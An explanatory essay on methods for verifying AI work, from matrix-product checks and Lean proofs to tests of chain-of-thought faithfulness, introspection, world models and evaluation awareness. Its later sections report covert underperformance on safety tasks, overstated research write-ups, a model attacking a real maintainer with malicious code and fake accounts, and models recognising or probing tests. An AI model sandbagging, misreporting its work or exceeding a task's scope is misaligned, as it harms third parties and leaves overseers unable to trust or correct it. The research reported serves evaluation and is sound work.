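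The program must commit to C before the verifier draws r. If the program had r = (1, 1) in advance, it could pass the check with (11, 11) as the bottom row, because 11 + 11 is also 22. A recording can pass a predictable gesture test for the same reason.

Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. One round of the check takes at most three million, and 20 rounds take at most 60 million. The difference grows with the size of the matrices.

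Neural networks consist largely of matrix products, so the check can be applied to them. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh's *Slalom* (2019) uses it to let a small trusted processor verify work done by a fast untrusted one. The check can show that a provider computed a network's matrix products correctly, but not that the network's answer is true.

### Proofs that a program can check

A mathematical proof can also be much easier to check than to find. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The verifier's challenge is a statement written in Lean, and the response is a proof that the kernel accepts. The challenge can stay public for years, because knowing a false statement in advance does not help anyone prove it.

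The startup Physical Superintelligence used this method in November 2026 for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture is roughly that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), the company's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) notes that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

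The certificate makes the model's honesty and confidence irrelevant, but people still have to check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For instance, a theorem about "every even prime greater than 2" is easy to prove because no such primes exist. Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than reading the proof.

Most claims can't be stated this precisely, including a model's explanation of how it reached an answer. But a verifier can test that explanation by planting a cause for the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

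### Planting a hint

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. When a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

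As with answers that change under pressure, some of these switches happen by chance. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 200 questions, but would have switched on 40 of them without the hint. If it mentions the hint in 50 of the 200 answers, the apparent rate of disclosure is 25%, but the rate among the 160 switches that the hint caused could be as high as 31%. Chen and colleagues corrected for these chance switches.

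The results depend heavily on the model and the hint. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A verifier who tested only harmful hints would greatly overrate the model's explanations.

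Models also give misleading explanations when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for cases where a model gives the same answer to logically contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. At least one argument must be wrong, and the repeated yes suggests that neither explains the answer. Reasoning models did this less often than other models.

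### Planting a concept

Jack Lindsey's experiment, described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), plants the cause inside the network. It takes three steps:

1. Record the network's internal activity while it reads text in capital letters, and subtract the activity for the same text in ordinary type. The difference represents the concept "all caps".
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a thought, and then either add the recorded difference to its activity or, in control trials, add nothing.
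3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.

Models sometimes identified the injection and named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, did so in about a fifth of trials at the most favourable setting, and it almost never reported an injection in the control trials. It reported the injection at the start of its reply, before the concept could have influenced any text the model might have inferred it from. But the model described the thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments prompted by the question.

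A positive report is therefore much better evidence than a negative one. Suppose a verifier injects a concept in half the trials, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) does in a follow-up, and the model notices one injection in five with no false alarms. Every positive report is then correct, but after a negative one there is still about a 44% chance that the verifier injected a concept.

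The experiment tests whether a model can report on one artificial change. It gives little information about ordinary explanations, where nobody knows the right answer. It also requires access to the network's internals, which a company's customers rarely have.

### Accurate orbits without the law of gravity

Developers often claim that a generator has learned how the world works, and accurate predictions seem to support this. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) designed a probe to test whether a model that predicts accurately has also learned the underlying law. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

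The probe gives the trained network a little more training on a new task and tests how it extrapolates. If the network has learned Newtonian mechanics, its extrapolations should depend on each system's state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this state. After training on them, the network often made similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in nearly the same state.

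They then trained it to predict the force between a planet and its star, which is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. Someone who knows this law needs only one labelled point per orbit. If the force is 8 units at one distance, it is 2 units at twice that distance. The network had two labelled points in each test orbit, yet its predictions did not follow the law. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. On five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. A simple method that received the true state led to the correct law every time.

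A small planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the network may have been unable to learn it from positions. Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose movements depend on both masses. The result was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

The network may have learned only what it needed to predict the next position. Vafa and colleagues found signs of this in the board game Othello. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often produced a wrong board that had the same legal next moves as the real one.

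This matters for claims that a video generator understands physics. Benchmarks of generated video score the motion on the screen. Like the network's accurate orbits, a high score shows that the generator reproduces certain events well, which is enough for forgery. It is weaker evidence about events unlike those in the training data. To support a claim of understanding, a developer could train the generator briefly on a new quantity, such as the force on a falling ball, and test whether its predictions follow the physical law.

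Vafa and colleagues did not test video generators, and a network trained on many kinds of scenes might learn more general rules than one trained only on orbits. They did run a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each received the positions in five solar systems and ten force values per system, without being told that the values were forces. Most predictions were poor, but this is weak evidence about whether the models knew Newton's law, because they first had to guess what the numbers were. Someone must also specify the law in advance, so the probe can reject a proposed account of what a network has learned but can't discover the right one.

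### The same task under two labels

A model may also do worse work than it is capable of and not disclose it. A single poor result is weak evidence of this, because models fail at many hard tasks. A verifier can instead give the model many pairs of tasks that differ only in their stated purpose and compare the results.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) varied the framing of matched coding tasks after staff saw the company's model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as capabilities research, but about 10% when they were framed as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, which suggests that the safety versions were not simply harder.

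OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Even with the capabilities framing, the model left 84% of items incomplete, so a failed attempt looks normal to a monitor that inspects one piece of work at a time. The difference shows up only across many attempts. If the items were independent, a tester would need about 490 in each version for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 10% and 16%. Items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the tester would need more than that.

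The comparison shows that the framing affected the work. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, but it found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts and grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. But the model did not refuse openly, so a user who received its work would have had no warning.

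### Rerunning the work

When a model reports an experimental result, a verifier can rerun the experiment. This catches invented numbers, and also the honest mistake of picking the best of many attempts and taking its score at face value. Suppose a model tries 20 training methods, none better than the standard one, and each run's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will appear to be about 1.9 points better than the standard method. If the verifier reruns it with new random seeds, the average gain will be zero.

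In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let each spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. A reader with only the write-up would have had to run the method to learn how little it achieved. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

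Rerunning an experiment can confirm a number but not the conclusion drawn from it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI research use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the people who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Rerunning the experiments would not have settled whether those judgements were right.

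### Statements and behaviour in a simulated attack

A verifier can also test whether a model's answers predict its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this after an incident in July 2026. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and its internet access was switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a simulated persona.

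In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated that run without internet access. In long runs, a written summary replaces the full record of the work when the record becomes too long. The researchers stopped the run just before the model submitted the malicious code and added to the summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

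With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Anthropic's Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they had said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm.

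Follow-up questions would therefore have been falsely reassuring. Reading the models' private reasoning was not reliable either. Depending on the model, the reasoning considered possible harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack. Mythos 5 often justified its attack with poor arguments, for instance that a file of instructions for AI coding assistants meant that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such files. A monitor that trusted this reasoning could have concluded that the attack was part of the exercise.

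### When the model recognises the test

The main objection to all these behavioural experiments is that a model may recognise a test and act differently in ordinary use. During a test, it may attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and expects no consequences, or it may behave unusually well because it suspects its conduct is being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues encountered both problems when they tested eight models on 100 simulated security tasks. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

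| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra was usually right that the results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they suspected much more often that the task was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that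 Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation. According to the newsletter Transformer, the evaluator Apollo Research concluded that GPT-6 Astra's awareness of being tested made Apollo's tests somewhat useless.

A model can inspect a simulated task for signs that it is a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three leading companies did best in its family.

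The formula that limits passive detectors implies that an AUC of 0.89 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.53 between the two groups of transcripts, so testers have a lot of room to make their tests more realistic. But the real conversations came from public sources and may not resemble a company's private traffic, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

Models with tools can also probe their surroundings. In one simulated run, Mythos 5 examined the security certificate of what appeared to be the code-hosting site GitHub. It reasoned that the site must be real because no simulator could have a genuine certificate. This was wrong because the simulator had also made up the certificate check.

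### How testers can respond

One reply is that recognising a test need not change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than one percentage point between the two settings.

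Other experiments suggest the opposite. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who changed how often a model took covert actions by adding thoughts about being tested to its reasoning or removing them. It also cites evidence that models may behave more safely because they learned about tests in training, even when they never mention a test. So a model that doesn't mention a test may still have noticed it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that simple classifiers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of all six models it examined. The effect seems to vary between models, so testers have to measure it for each one.

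Testers with access to a model's internals can try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with users. They knew how it should behave after the adjustment because they had trained the behaviour into it. A tester of a commercial model would not know whether the adjustment had worked completely.

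Outsiders can also run more realistic tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a test whose transcripts the models could not reliably tell from real use. It found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. In a later round of tests, UK AISI also started models partway through a task in which sabotage had already begun. It reports that Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. The institute advises caution about these figures because models increasingly recognise tests.

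Li and colleagues recommend that testers publish how recognisable a test is alongside its safety results. Järviniemi and colleagues say that bad behaviour in a test should count as important evidence even if the model states that its surroundings are simulated. Mythos 5 has also stated that real people were simulated. Good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is much weaker evidence.

Checkable work avoids much of the problem, because a model that recognises the matrix check or a demand for a Lean proof can still pass reliably only by giving a correct answer. But recognition can affect how hard the model tries. If the model returns no proof, the verifier can't tell whether the model couldn't find one or held back, as GPT-6 Astra seems to have done on the safety tasks.
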